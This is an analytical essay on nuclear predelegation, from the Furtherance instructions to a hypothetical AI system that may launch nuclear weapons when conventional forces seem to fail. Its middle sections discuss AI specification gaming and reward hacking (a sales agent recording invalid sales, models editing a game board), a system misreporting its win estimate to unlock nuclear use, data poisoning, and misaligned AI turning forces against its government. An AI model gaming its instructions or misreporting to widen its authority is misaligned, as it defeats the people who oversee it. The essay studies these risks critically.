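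Fourteen months later, McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that the Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson on the instructions on the evening of 4 March 1964, at a meeting that also covered Cuba and nuclear air-defence weapons for Canada. McNamara sent his recommendation ten days later, with one observation that censors have removed. Johnson approved the instructions on 26 March, understanding them to be "basically the same" as the ones that Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had "continued in effect."

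Kennedy had "continued" the instructions mainly by leaving them in place, but by 1964 his inaction counted as a precedent. Johnson also asked Bundy to check with McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the text reflected their "coordinated views." The two men known to have objected to the instructions were now helping to renew them, for reasons not given in the released papers. They may have thought the simplified text was safer, or that having no instructions would be worse.

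The notes of the 4 March meeting contain a mistake about who would be in charge if the military could not reach the president. According to the notes, the vice president would decide, and if there was no vice president, "the power is in McNamara's hands." The country had no vice president at the time, because Johnson had become president after Kennedy's assassination. But Burr points out that the Speaker of the House was next in the legal line of succession. Commanders following the notes could have taken orders from McNamara instead of the Speaker.

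That September, predelegation became an issue in the presidential election. Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, had talked about it, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. The National Security Archive reports that on 22 September Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. Johnson never corrected the record, and officials could not openly discuss the terms of the instructions without exposing his denial as false.

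Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, released in January 1964, had already satirized this kind of arrangement. A deranged general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union under "Plan R," an emergency plan that lets a lower-level commander order nuclear retaliation if an enemy attack has disrupted the chain of command. When the president protests that only he can authorize nuclear weapons, another general reminds him that he approved the plan after a senator complained that the American deterrent lacked credibility. The film is not evidence of what real presidents remembered. Johnson, unlike the president in the film, had approved his instructions only months before he denied them.

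### What Furtherance ordered

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. Johnson's advisers raised them with him again on 14 October 1968, during a day of meetings mostly about Vietnam. Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara as defense secretary that year, explained that there were orders for releasing nuclear weapons if the president "has been killed or cannot be found." Johnson had approved those orders four and a half years earlier and may have forgotten them, or Clifford may have been explaining them to others in the room.

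According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Clifford recommended three changes. The existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. The new orders would allow a response against only one of them, and a limited response, since the attack might be small or accidental. A conventional attack would bring a conventional response, "not nuclear as is now in the plan." Commanders would also receive two documents instead of one. Burr explains that the second summarized American nuclear agreements with other countries.

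Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called the change essential and added, "This was dangerous." General Earle Wheeler, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he had consulted all the chiefs and commanders, and he recommended approval. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Accounts differ on how far the old orders treated a conventional attack like a nuclear one. Burr reads the notes as meaning that commanders would have launched the full strike on both countries even after a conventional attack. But the National Security Archive (2018) later described the 1964 orders as requiring confirmation that nuclear weapons had exploded on American territory. Clifford also listed the full response and the conventional attack as separate items. More likely, the orders called for the full strike after a nuclear attack on the United States and a smaller nuclear response after a conventional attack,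 probably on American forces overseas. This is uncertain because censors have removed most of the 1964 text.

Even on the narrower reading, the orders could have led to a catastrophe by mistake. A Soviet missile launched by accident would produce a real nuclear explosion on American soil. If it also killed the president, or cut the commanders off from him and his successors, the confirmation rule would be satisfied and the full response would follow. McNamara had worried about something close to this in 1963.

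The second change bears most directly on the insufficiency trigger. As far as the released papers show, it ended the permission for a general in Europe to use nuclear weapons if he was cut off from Washington and losing a conventional battle. The commanders who held that permission had been consulted, and nobody at the meeting recorded an objection from them. A living president could still order first use, because the change applied only to commanders acting without a president.

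### Why China stayed on the target list

Officials had known about the problem with China for years. The first unified American nuclear war plan, drawn up in 1960, would have struck China along with the Soviet Union, and the head of the Marine Corps, General David Shoup, objected that this was "unfair" if China had done nothing to invite it. An update to the plan soon let the president spare individual countries. According to the National Security Archive, American officials calculated in 1961 that a full attack would kill or injure 53 percent of the people in Chinese cities.

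The Furtherance instructions did not keep up with the split between Moscow and Beijing. In March 1964, soon after Johnson's decision, General Andrew Goodpaster of the Joint Staff clarified that "Sino-Soviet" in the instructions covered all Soviet and Chinese allies and satellites except Yugoslavia. The alliance was already breaking down, and the war plan allowed for this, so a living president could spare China, but a commander carrying out a dead president's orders could not.

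The White House summary that Bundy gave Johnson in September 1964 described the retaliation as directed at the Soviet Union. Anyone who relied on the summary, possibly including Johnson himself, could easily have missed that the order also covered China.

His staff had more reason to notice. The Johnson Library's list of withheld papers indicates that Rostow and officials at the State and Defense Departments exchanged memoranda about problems with Furtherance from 1965 to 1967. Burr cannot say why the correction took until the last months of Johnson's presidency, even though McNamara had favoured more flexible nuclear plans. NATO's 1967 decision to move away from an automatic nuclear response may have made the old terms harder to defend. Clifford's arrival may also have helped, because he had not recommended the existing text.

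The commanders did not receive their briefings on the changes until 4 November, twenty days after Johnson approved them. The new instructions could not take effect before the briefings, so the orders that Rostow had called dangerous presumably stayed in force until then.

### How an AI system would change the problem

Secrecy kept the instructions from people who might have found the problems. According to Burr, even top-secret studies on weaknesses in the nuclear command system could not freely discuss the advance authorizations. Such secrecy should be easier to avoid with an AI system, because its testers would have to know about the clause authorizing nuclear use. But if a small group adds the clause after testing, the engineers will have certified a system with different instructions from the one that goes into service.

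Later leaders could lose sight of standing nuclear orders more easily if an AI system held them. Kennedy inherited orders written for Eisenhower's generals, but the government had to explain such orders to each new commander, and in 1968 the Joint Chiefs would not put the revised text into effect until every commander had been briefed. When technicians replace an AI model, they can copy the old instructions into the new system in seconds without anyone discussing them. A new leader could then inherit an authorization they never agreed to, along with a model that nobody has tested with it.

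Engineers could build the system so that the authorization, unlike a paper order, stops working unless the current president has approved it for the current model. If a president did nothing, as Kennedy did, the authorization would lapse. An expiry date would also end old permissions that nobody thinks to cancel. In 1968, for example, the Pentagon was still reminding commanders of air-defence authority dating from 1956.

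If the clause had an expiry date, it might lapse in the middle of a crisis, when an enemy could take advantage of the gap. Presidents could avoid this by renewing early, but getting them to read what they are renewing is harder. Johnson received a briefing in 1964 and still approved an order that covered China. A useful renewal process would require the president to answer specific questions, such as which countries the system may attack and what happens after an accidental launch, and would record the answers.

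AI could help find terms that have outlived their purpose. A program that compared Furtherance with the war plan could have flagged that only one of them allowed China to be spared. Checking documents this way requires no authority over weapons. A general carrying out an order that said "Sino-Soviet" in 1967 would have known that the two countries had fallen out, and he might have hesitated before attacking both. An AI system carrying out the order could have the same information, but its designers would have to decide whether it may act on it. It will attack both countries if they train it to follow the text strictly, but if they let it depart from the text when circumstances have changed, the president can no longer be sure what the authorization permits.

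Advance authorization is also hard to cancel. Malinovsky could ask Pliyev to confirm that he had received the ban, but he could not stop Pliyev from ignoring it. A similar acknowledgement from an AI system would prove even less, because a backup copy might still be running under the old instructions. Disconnecting the system from the weapons is more reliable, and inspectors can check it directly. This is easier than disarming 43,000 soldiers on an island, provided that somebody has kept an accurate list of every copy and connection.

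Outsiders would have more trouble detecting an AI system's advance authorization than the Americans had detecting the weapons in Cuba. American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the launchers there, although analysts misjudged what they carried. An authorization written into software has no visible equipment of its own, so an enemy might learn of it only if the government announced it. The enemy would then have little way to check whether the announcement was true or whether a later cancellation had taken effect.

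It is also uncertain whether the American government ever ended its own arrangements. Johnson's staff apparently passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's incoming national security adviser, but the available record does not show whether Nixon changed the policy. Research by the nuclear specialist Bruce Blair, cited by the National Security Archive, indicates that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. When the first documents came out in 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quoted an official as saying that the White House would not comment. Other sources said that some elements of predelegation still existed.

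## Why the judgment that conventional means have failed is a dangerous trigger

An AI system working under the invented clause would collect reports on the war, forecast how it will end, and compare the forecast with a threshold. It would then either turn to nuclear forces or continue with conventional ones and repeat the assessment when new reports came in.

### Terms with no agreed measure

A small change in the authorization's wording would let the system use nuclear weapons in a stalemate. If the drafter requires conventional forces to be "insufficient to win" instead of "insufficient to prevent defeat," an army in a stalemate meets the condition because it isn't winning, even though it isn't facing defeat.

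What counts as winning also depends on political aims, which governments change during a war. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States and its allies fought to push the invaders back across the border. By October they were trying to unify the peninsula. After China intervened, President Truman's government responded to the shortfall in conventional forces by giving up on unification, and the allies eventually accepted an armistice near the original line. An AI system working under an authorization signed in October would have kept measuring success by unification, and within months it would have judged conventional forces insufficient.

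A leader could tell the system that the government has lowered its aims, but governments are often slow to admit this, even internally. They may also fear that the enemy will find out and demand more.

"Conventional means" is just as open to interpretation. The phrase might cover reserves that the army has not yet trained, an ally that has not decided whether to fight, or a blockade that needs a year to work. Its application to options the leader has forbidden is even less clear. Suppose a president bans conventional strikes on the enemy's home territory to keep the war small. If the system counts those strikes as available, conventional means may still be sufficient. But the wording also permits the system to count them as unavailable, in which case the president's restraint would help satisfy the condition for nuclear use, a result no president would want.

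The system would have to fill these gaps with its own criterion. A capable language model would probably know what the signer meant, but it might not act on that knowledge. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. When asked what the user wanted, all but the smallest models correctly said each time that the user wanted more than one. Llama-3.1-70B still handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000.

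Other models in the study gave more generously, and all of them are now old. The researchers created the conflict on purpose by giving each model a goal opposed to the user's. But an authorization clause could create a similar conflict by accident if the system is ordered to win and only a vague word keeps it from using its strongest weapons.

### How often the trigger would be wrong

Even with a clear criterion the system would make mistakes, and the rarer the real cases are, the larger the share of its triggers that would be false. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any actual system. Suppose conventional forces are truly insufficient in 1 of every 100 assessments. The system detects 95 percent of those cases and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the others. Over 10,000 assessments, the results would look like this:

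| | Forces truly insufficient | Forces still sufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System triggers | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| System does not trigger | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 triggers, about 32 percent, are correct. The system is quite accurate on any single assessment, but it has 99 times as many opportunities for a false trigger as for a correct one.

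Even if the state switched the system on only when a war looked desperate, roughly one nuclear use in six could be a mistake. A defender could propose this restriction and object that 1 in 100 is too low for a war that is going badly. If half of the assessments were then real cases, 98 percent of the triggers would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. But the rate would probably be higher, because in a desperate war the situations that an army can still save look much like the ones it cannot. At a rate of 20 percent, about 83 percent of the triggers would be correct.

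Frequent assessment adds to the risk. A much better system, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, would make 720 assessments if it assessed the war every hour for 30 days. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false trigger would be about 51 percent (1 − 0.999^720).

To get the monthly risk below 1 percent, the designers would need an hourly false-alarm rate of about 1 in 72,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take around 215,000 independent tests without a false alarm, and somebody would have to know the right answer in each test. As *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out, people can recognize a bad output only if they can compare it with ground truth. For a forecast of defeat, the ground truth is how the war would have ended without nuclear weapons. A simulation can supply an ending, but that ending depends on what its programmers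 assumed.

In practice, the hourly errors would not be independent, because the system would use mostly the same reports each time. This partly helps the defender. If all assessments made on one day shared the same error, the month would contain only 30 separate chances of a false trigger, and the risk would fall from 51 percent to about 3 percent.

Shared errors also defeat an obvious safety measure, making the system wait until it has reached the same finding several times in a row. Three consecutive false alarms would be a one-in-a-billion event if the errors were independent, but when errors are shared, the later assessments mostly repeat the original mistake.

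Errors are also likely to cluster in conditions absent from the system's training, such as a broken communications network or a new enemy tactic. Oliver Guest, in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, calls this weakness brittleness and singles it out as a reason an AI system with launch authority might fire when nobody wanted it to. The system's average error rate in peacetime exercises could therefore be far lower than its error rate at the worst point of a war.

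The designers could require two models to agree. In the original example, two models with independent errors would raise a joint false alarm in 0.04 percent of the cases where forces were still sufficient, and 96 percent of their joint triggers would be correct. If the second model repeated half of the first model's false alarms, about 48 percent of joint triggers would be correct. If it repeated all of the first model's errors, that share would be 32 percent, the same as with one model.

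Besides reading the same intelligence, two models may have learned from much of the same text. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a reliance on shared models that removes the differences in thinking that help people notice what the models have missed. Extra sensors do not always help either. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI system combining all the American warning data would almost certainly have treated as real a training tape that someone loaded by mistake in 1979.

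Even if the AI system correctly judges that conventional forces have failed, using nuclear weapons may be the wrong decision. Nuclear weapons might not prevent defeat either, and the enemy's retaliation might be worse than defeat. Under the advance authorization, the failure of conventional forces is enough for the system to use nuclear weapons, whereas a leader facing the same facts could choose to accept defeat.

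### What the system gains when conventional forces fail

The calculations above assume that the system's errors are random. A system with orders to win could also be biased towards finding that conventional forces have failed, because that finding would allow it to use nuclear weapons.

Suppose the clause permits nuclear use when the chance of winning conventionally falls below 40 percent. The system estimates a 70 percent chance of winning with conventional forces alone and an 80 percent chance if it can also use nuclear weapons. Reporting 70 percent would limit it to conventional forces, while reporting 35 percent would let it use both. A system whose only objective is victory would therefore have a reason to report the false figure.

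The designers could make the system subtract a penalty from the estimated chance of winning with nuclear weapons. A penalty of 20 percentage points would outweigh the 10-point gain in this example, but it would still permit nuclear use in a war where nuclear weapons would raise the chance of winning from 10 to 50 percent. This could work if the designers chose the right penalty and the system correctly estimated what nuclear weapons would achieve. But the penalty would then largely replace the 40 percent threshold in determining when the system used nuclear weapons, and whoever set it would be deciding how bad a nuclear war is compared with a lost one.

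The system could declare too early that conventional forces have failed without deliberately lying. Suppose developers train it on simulated wars, and it wins more often in the runs where it gives up early on conventional forces. Training would then reinforce giving up early. The system might also learn to use its conventional forces carelessly, since losing them would do little to reduce its chance of winning.

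Researchers call this kind of behavior specification gaming, which means that a model scores well on the measure it has been given by doing something its developers or users did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which models could do this. In one, the model is a sales agent on the last day of the quarter. It reads its email and records confirmed sales, but it can reach its quota only by recording invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount.

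This setting produced some of the highest rates of gaming in the study. Every leading model the researchers tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. A developer who trained a military system to win simulated wars would probably use some form of reinforcement learning too.

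The sales agent resembles the system under the clause because both keep the record that shows whether they have met a condition. But the agent's false entry raises its score directly. A false finding that conventional forces have failed would only give the system another way to win, so the system would have to plan further ahead to benefit from it. Models may also be much more careful with nuclear weapons than with sales figures. The experiment is good evidence that an incentive like this can affect capable models, but it cannot show how often a military system would act on such an incentive.

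The rate of reward hacking also varies widely between models. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found overall rates from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three newer models an impossible task and an explicit limit, and none broke the limit under default conditions. A government could therefore choose a model that rarely games its instructions.

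But short tests might miss the problem. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three of the five models exploited a shortcut when they could remember earlier rounds. They often found it only after several wins and losses, and after using it once, they almost always used it again. A system that assessed a war every hour for a month would have many chances to find a similar shortcut.

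An AI system that games its instructions will not always choose the more aggressive option. In Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models told not to lose at tic-tac-toe often quit to avoid a risky move, while others edited the board. Whoever drafts the authorization would have trouble predicting which shortcut a wartime system would find.

Clear instructions help a great deal. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to record invalid sales, gaming in the sales setting fell almost to zero. They warn that developers would rarely know every exploit in advance, and so could not forbid them all this precisely. In a data-entry setting, they told the models to skip any task they could not do. The share of runs with a made-up answer then fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which was at 7 percent.

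The military equivalent would be to limit the system to reporting that conventional forces are failing. It would have much less to gain from a false report, because the report would not release any weapons. But a person would then decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the advance authorization would no longer exist.

### What the opponent would do

The deterrence case for such a clause is that an opponent who knows about it might decide not to attack. If a war starts anyway, each conventional success brings the opponent closer to being hit by a nuclear strike. This gives the opponent a strong reason to disable the system early by attacking the command centres and data links it depends on.

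An attack meant to stop the AI system could also damage nuclear command, and the defender's leaders could mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. The Arms Control Association warns that conventional and nuclear command systems are "entangled," meaning they share equipment or depend on each other. The American plan for connecting conventional command networks includes integration with nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) among its main tasks.

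An opponent might need fewer resources to feed the system false data indicating that the defence was holding. One method is data poisoning, in which an attacker secretly tampers with the data that a system learns from. The Arms Control Association adds that a state could become overconfident in its own poisoning and take risks it would otherwise avoid. An army that wrongly believed it had fooled the system might continue an offensive it would otherwise have stopped, and so trigger the clause.

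Ordinary military deception could make an AI system more pessimistic about a conventional war, because armies often try to look stronger than they are. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and fake radio traffic to invent an army group in southeast England, and German intelligence overestimated Allied strength. If an AI system believed a similar deception, it could launch a nuclear strike in response to a trick that the opponent meant only as a distraction.

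A third party might want to provoke nuclear use. Guest raises the possibility that a state or terrorist group could start a nuclear war between others by making an early warning system show a false attack. If the AI were authorized to act when conventional forces seemed to be failing, the third party would need to fake a collapsing front, and a report of that is harder to check than a report of a missile launch.

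False information can also reach commanders without any hostile act. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated during the war with Iran in spring 2026 and falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The US military nearly intercepted and boarded the ship, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a nonprofit that interviewed 32 experts about such technologies, reports a concern from the interviews that even a human in the loop may not be enough if AI makes the underlying information unreliable.

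If both sides have a clause, each can set off the other. If the condition in both is "insufficient to win," a stalemate would satisfy both at once. If it is "insufficient to prevent defeat," normally only one side is really losing at first. But if that side's system uses nuclear weapons on the other's army, the other side may face defeat within hours, triggering its own clause without either leader having made a decision since signing. Having two systems also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each has the 51 percent monthly risk calculated above, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one triggers falsely in a given month is about 76 percent.

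Guest is sceptical about a related fear, "flash escalation," in which autonomous weapons on both sides react to each other so fast that the fighting turns nuclear. Autonomous weapons are likely to operate where communications are poor, which would slow escalation, and nuclear powers have fought each other before without using nuclear weapons. The objection about communications matters less for two standing clauses, because they could trigger each other over several days without either leader deciding anything.

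Guest notes that a state might bluff about having such a clause, because rivals could hardly verify it. For the same reason, a state would struggle to prove that its clause was narrow. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this problem with nuclear arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, and they could do so by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable test for what an AI system will do.

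### When the leader wants to cancel

A leader may most want to cancel the authorization when the war looks worst. Negotiators could be close to a ceasefire while the army is still retreating. If the talks are secret, the system may know only about the retreat.

The designers must decide whether the system keeps its authority if it loses contact with the leader. If it does, the leader can no longer cancel the authority, but if it doesn't, the enemy can turn the system off by jamming the link. For autonomous weapons in general, the Arms Control Association recommends binding rules that would make any device shut down when it loses radio contact with its human controllers. This rule would suit a trigger based on conventional failure, which is meant for a war in which the leader is alive and reachable. But military planners who wanted the authorization as a deterrent would probably press for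 it to continue, because they would be reluctant to let the enemy disable it so easily.

Even when the communications link works, a cancellation can arrive too late. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises "in the seconds before anyone can intervene." If the leader stopped the system after its first strike, the opponent would still have suffered a nuclear attack and might not believe that the leader had never ordered it.

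A compulsory waiting period would help. The system might announce its finding and then wait twelve hours, during which the leader could cancel the strike. The delay would usually do little harm, because conventional defeat tends to develop slowly. Shanahan points out that leaders may have only minutes to respond to a missile warning, but days or weeks for other nuclear decisions. The waiting period would put a human on the loop, but the leader would still have to be willing to overrule the machine. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. A leader in a losing war would also be under great pressure to let the system go ahead.

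### Torges on single points of failure

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) makes a broader argument about removing people from military command. It starts with how orders normally travel. A general orders the capture of an island, and officers at each level below turn that order into smaller ones, down to the course of a single ship. They are supposed to obey, but they can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A bad order from the top can therefore fail before anyone carries it out.

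An AI system in an officer's place might carry out every order it received. Torges thinks this is already starting with drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take orders from it. If militaries automated each higher level as well, one person could eventually control a force that always obeys. A foreign hacker or an insider planning a coup could exploit this. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could also turn the force against its own government. The risk increases well before full automation, since it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

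Nuclear forces already give a few people enormous power, and Torges borrows three kinds of safeguards from them. Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires authentication and well-protected communications. Containment limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and avoids giving the whole force the same vulnerability. Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves, which can require more than one party to agree or let those lower in the chain of command refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

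Under the invented clause, integrity of command would protect much less than usual. Authentication can stop an enemy from forging an order, but the system would not need an order to act. An enemy or a third party could set it off with forged evidence about the war. A strict limit on the number of weapons would limit the damage somewhat, but even one mistaken nuclear strike would be a catastrophe.

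Advance authorization would make command much less sound. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains that in every known arrangement, a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons passes down a human chain of command. If human crews still carried out the system's orders, they could in principle refuse, but they might have little reason to refuse a properly authorized order.

Torges expects leaders to accept the first two kinds of safeguards readily, because both protect their control. Leaders often resist checks on whether their orders are sound, because these checks limit what they can do and usually require their consent. A leader who signs the clause so that nobody can hesitate would have even less reason to agree to such checks.

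The argument does not fit nuclear command perfectly, because the American president can already order nuclear use alone and so is a single point of failure. The clause would add another, which an opponent could influence through data and which would lack the president's ability to reconsider.

### Would a narrower trigger solve the problem?

The best reply to all this is that the clause is badly drafted. A careful government could replace the forecast of defeat with a fact that people can check, and add strict limits. An improved version, also invented, might read:

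> If enemy ground forces have held a named city for 72 hours, as confirmed by satellite images and by officers in the area, the system may use a small, specified number of nuclear weapons against military forces. It must first wait twelve hours, during which the leader can cancel. The authority ends after ten days, or as soon as the system loses contact with the leader.

This is much safer than the original. It specifies what the system has to judge, and people can check that judgment independently. If the system wrongly reported the city's capture in 1 of every 100,000 hourly assessments, the risk of a false trigger over 30 days would be about 0.7 percent. The system would also find it harder to benefit from a false report, unless it commanded the city's defence, in which case it could make the condition true by defending the city badly.

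The capture of a city is only a proxy for defeat. Napoleon's army entered Moscow in September 1812 and held it for about five weeks, but Russia won the campaign. A clause authorizing nuclear use if Moscow fell would have taken effect anyway. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no proxy is "unhackable," meaning that pursuing it can never make the real goal worse. The result is less restrictive when the system can choose among only a few actions, so strict limits on its actions do help. But the drafter must still guess, years ahead, which fact will mean that the war is lost.

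An opponent that knew the condition would also adapt. It could surround the named city and take everything else, or attack the command system just before entering the city. The condition could not deter an opponent that did not know about it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists features that make an AI application in the nuclear field less risky, including low stakes, time for human review, clear criteria for evaluation and the ability to isolate a failure. The improved clause has a clear criterion and allows time for review, but the stakes are extremely high, and nobody can isolate a nuclear strike from the rest of a war.

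The time for review also weakens the case for using a machine. If officers can spend three days confirming that a city has fallen, and the leader then has twelve hours to cancel, there is time to ask the leader to decide. The clause would still make a difference if the leader chose to do nothing, because the strike would go ahead without a fresh order. But an enemy would know that the leader could cancel during those twelve hours, so the waiting period would make the threat less certain, even though it makes the clause safer.

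## What experiments on people show about delegating and automating nuclear threats

The main argument for automating a nuclear threat is that the enemy can no longer hope that the leader will back down. This argument goes back to Thomas Schelling, an economist whose 1960 and 1966 books shaped much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. Researchers have since tested part of the argument on British voters and politicians, and a series of crisis games has shown some of the conditions under which people hand over launch authority.

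### Why giving up control could make a threat believable

Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed enemy would usually be irrational, because the attacker can expect nuclear retaliation. The enemy knows this, which makes the threat hard to believe. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains Schelling's answer to this problem with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

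Schelling also imagined two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, which makes an accident more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance."

Leaders can also make nuclear threats more believable without automating them. They can threaten publicly, so that backing down would embarrass them, put their forces on high alert, or delegate launch authority to officers who may be less restrained than they are. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a person still has to choose to launch in all these cases. A computer does not factor in the enemy's retaliation unless its designers have programmed it to, so an automated threat could be more believable than any of these methods.

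A secret clause, however, deters nobody and still carries all the risks of a false trigger. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy life on earth after a nuclear attack but has not yet announced it, so the American general who sends the bombers does not know it exists. Eisenhower's secret instructions at least had a practical use if nobody could reach him, but an insufficiency clause mostly lacks that use.

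### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

The best-known American case for automation, Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), is more about time than credibility. They argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too few minutes to respond to a nuclear attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15. An engineer they quote thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them.

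Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to an AI system. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles that move by road and rail. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had as little warning as the United States and more reason to negotiate. With an AI system, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the system would detect the attack, choose the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces.

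They admitted that AI "is no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repeated practice, the way a program learns Go. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever option the country chose. A reply on the same defence website, War on the Rocks, called an autonomous system "a recipe for disaster." Seven weeks after the original article, Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, acknowledged that the interest had been "mostly critical" and said the provocative title was meant to attract readers.

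Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) sets out a more detailed plan than the one they published five years earlier. A newly elected president would meet with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each of a range of possible first strikes. In manual mode, the system would show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would authorize that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

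This is a standing authorization clause, and a much better one than the invented example. It has a known signer, a list of cases, an off switch and a plan for announcing it. Lowther and McGiffin say it gives the AI no decision-making authority, because the president has already decided. But a real attack may not match any of the scenarios well, and the system would then have to judge which is closest. Eisenhower had this problem in mind when he spoke of an infinite variety of conditions.

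Their trigger is also a nuclear attack on the United States, and the argument for a fast response depends on that. Conventional defeat usually comes slowly enough for a leader to decide what to do, so anyone who wants to automate the response to it has to rely mainly on Schelling's argument about credibility.

### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested that argument in three experiments in the United Kingdom. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. All of them read about an imagined crisis in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to attack the Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but he doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored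 the warning, and said how strongly they would support ignoring it.

Next they read that Putin had explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The researchers randomly assigned people in the public samples to read one of two versions. Putin kept control of the decision in one, while in the other Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected NATO's action. There were too few MPs to divide, so they read both versions in random order.

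The first public sample found the automated threat clearly more believable. On average, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) puts the effect on the public at over 13 points. Automation also made people more willing to back down. When the threat was automated, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11 percent when it was not.

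The second survey was a harder test because it left out the sentences that stated outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs' answers followed a different pattern:

| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
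|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely changed how likely the MPs thought nuclear use was, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line, a net difference of roughly ten people in a group this size. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two possible reasons. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down in the face of such an unusual threat. The experiment did not test either explanation.

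Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. Among the MPs, replacing the vague warning with an explicit threat under Putin's control raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 of a point, and automating the threat added only 0.18. In the first public sample, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. If these results hold more widely, a leader could get most of the benefit from an explicit threat without giving up any control.

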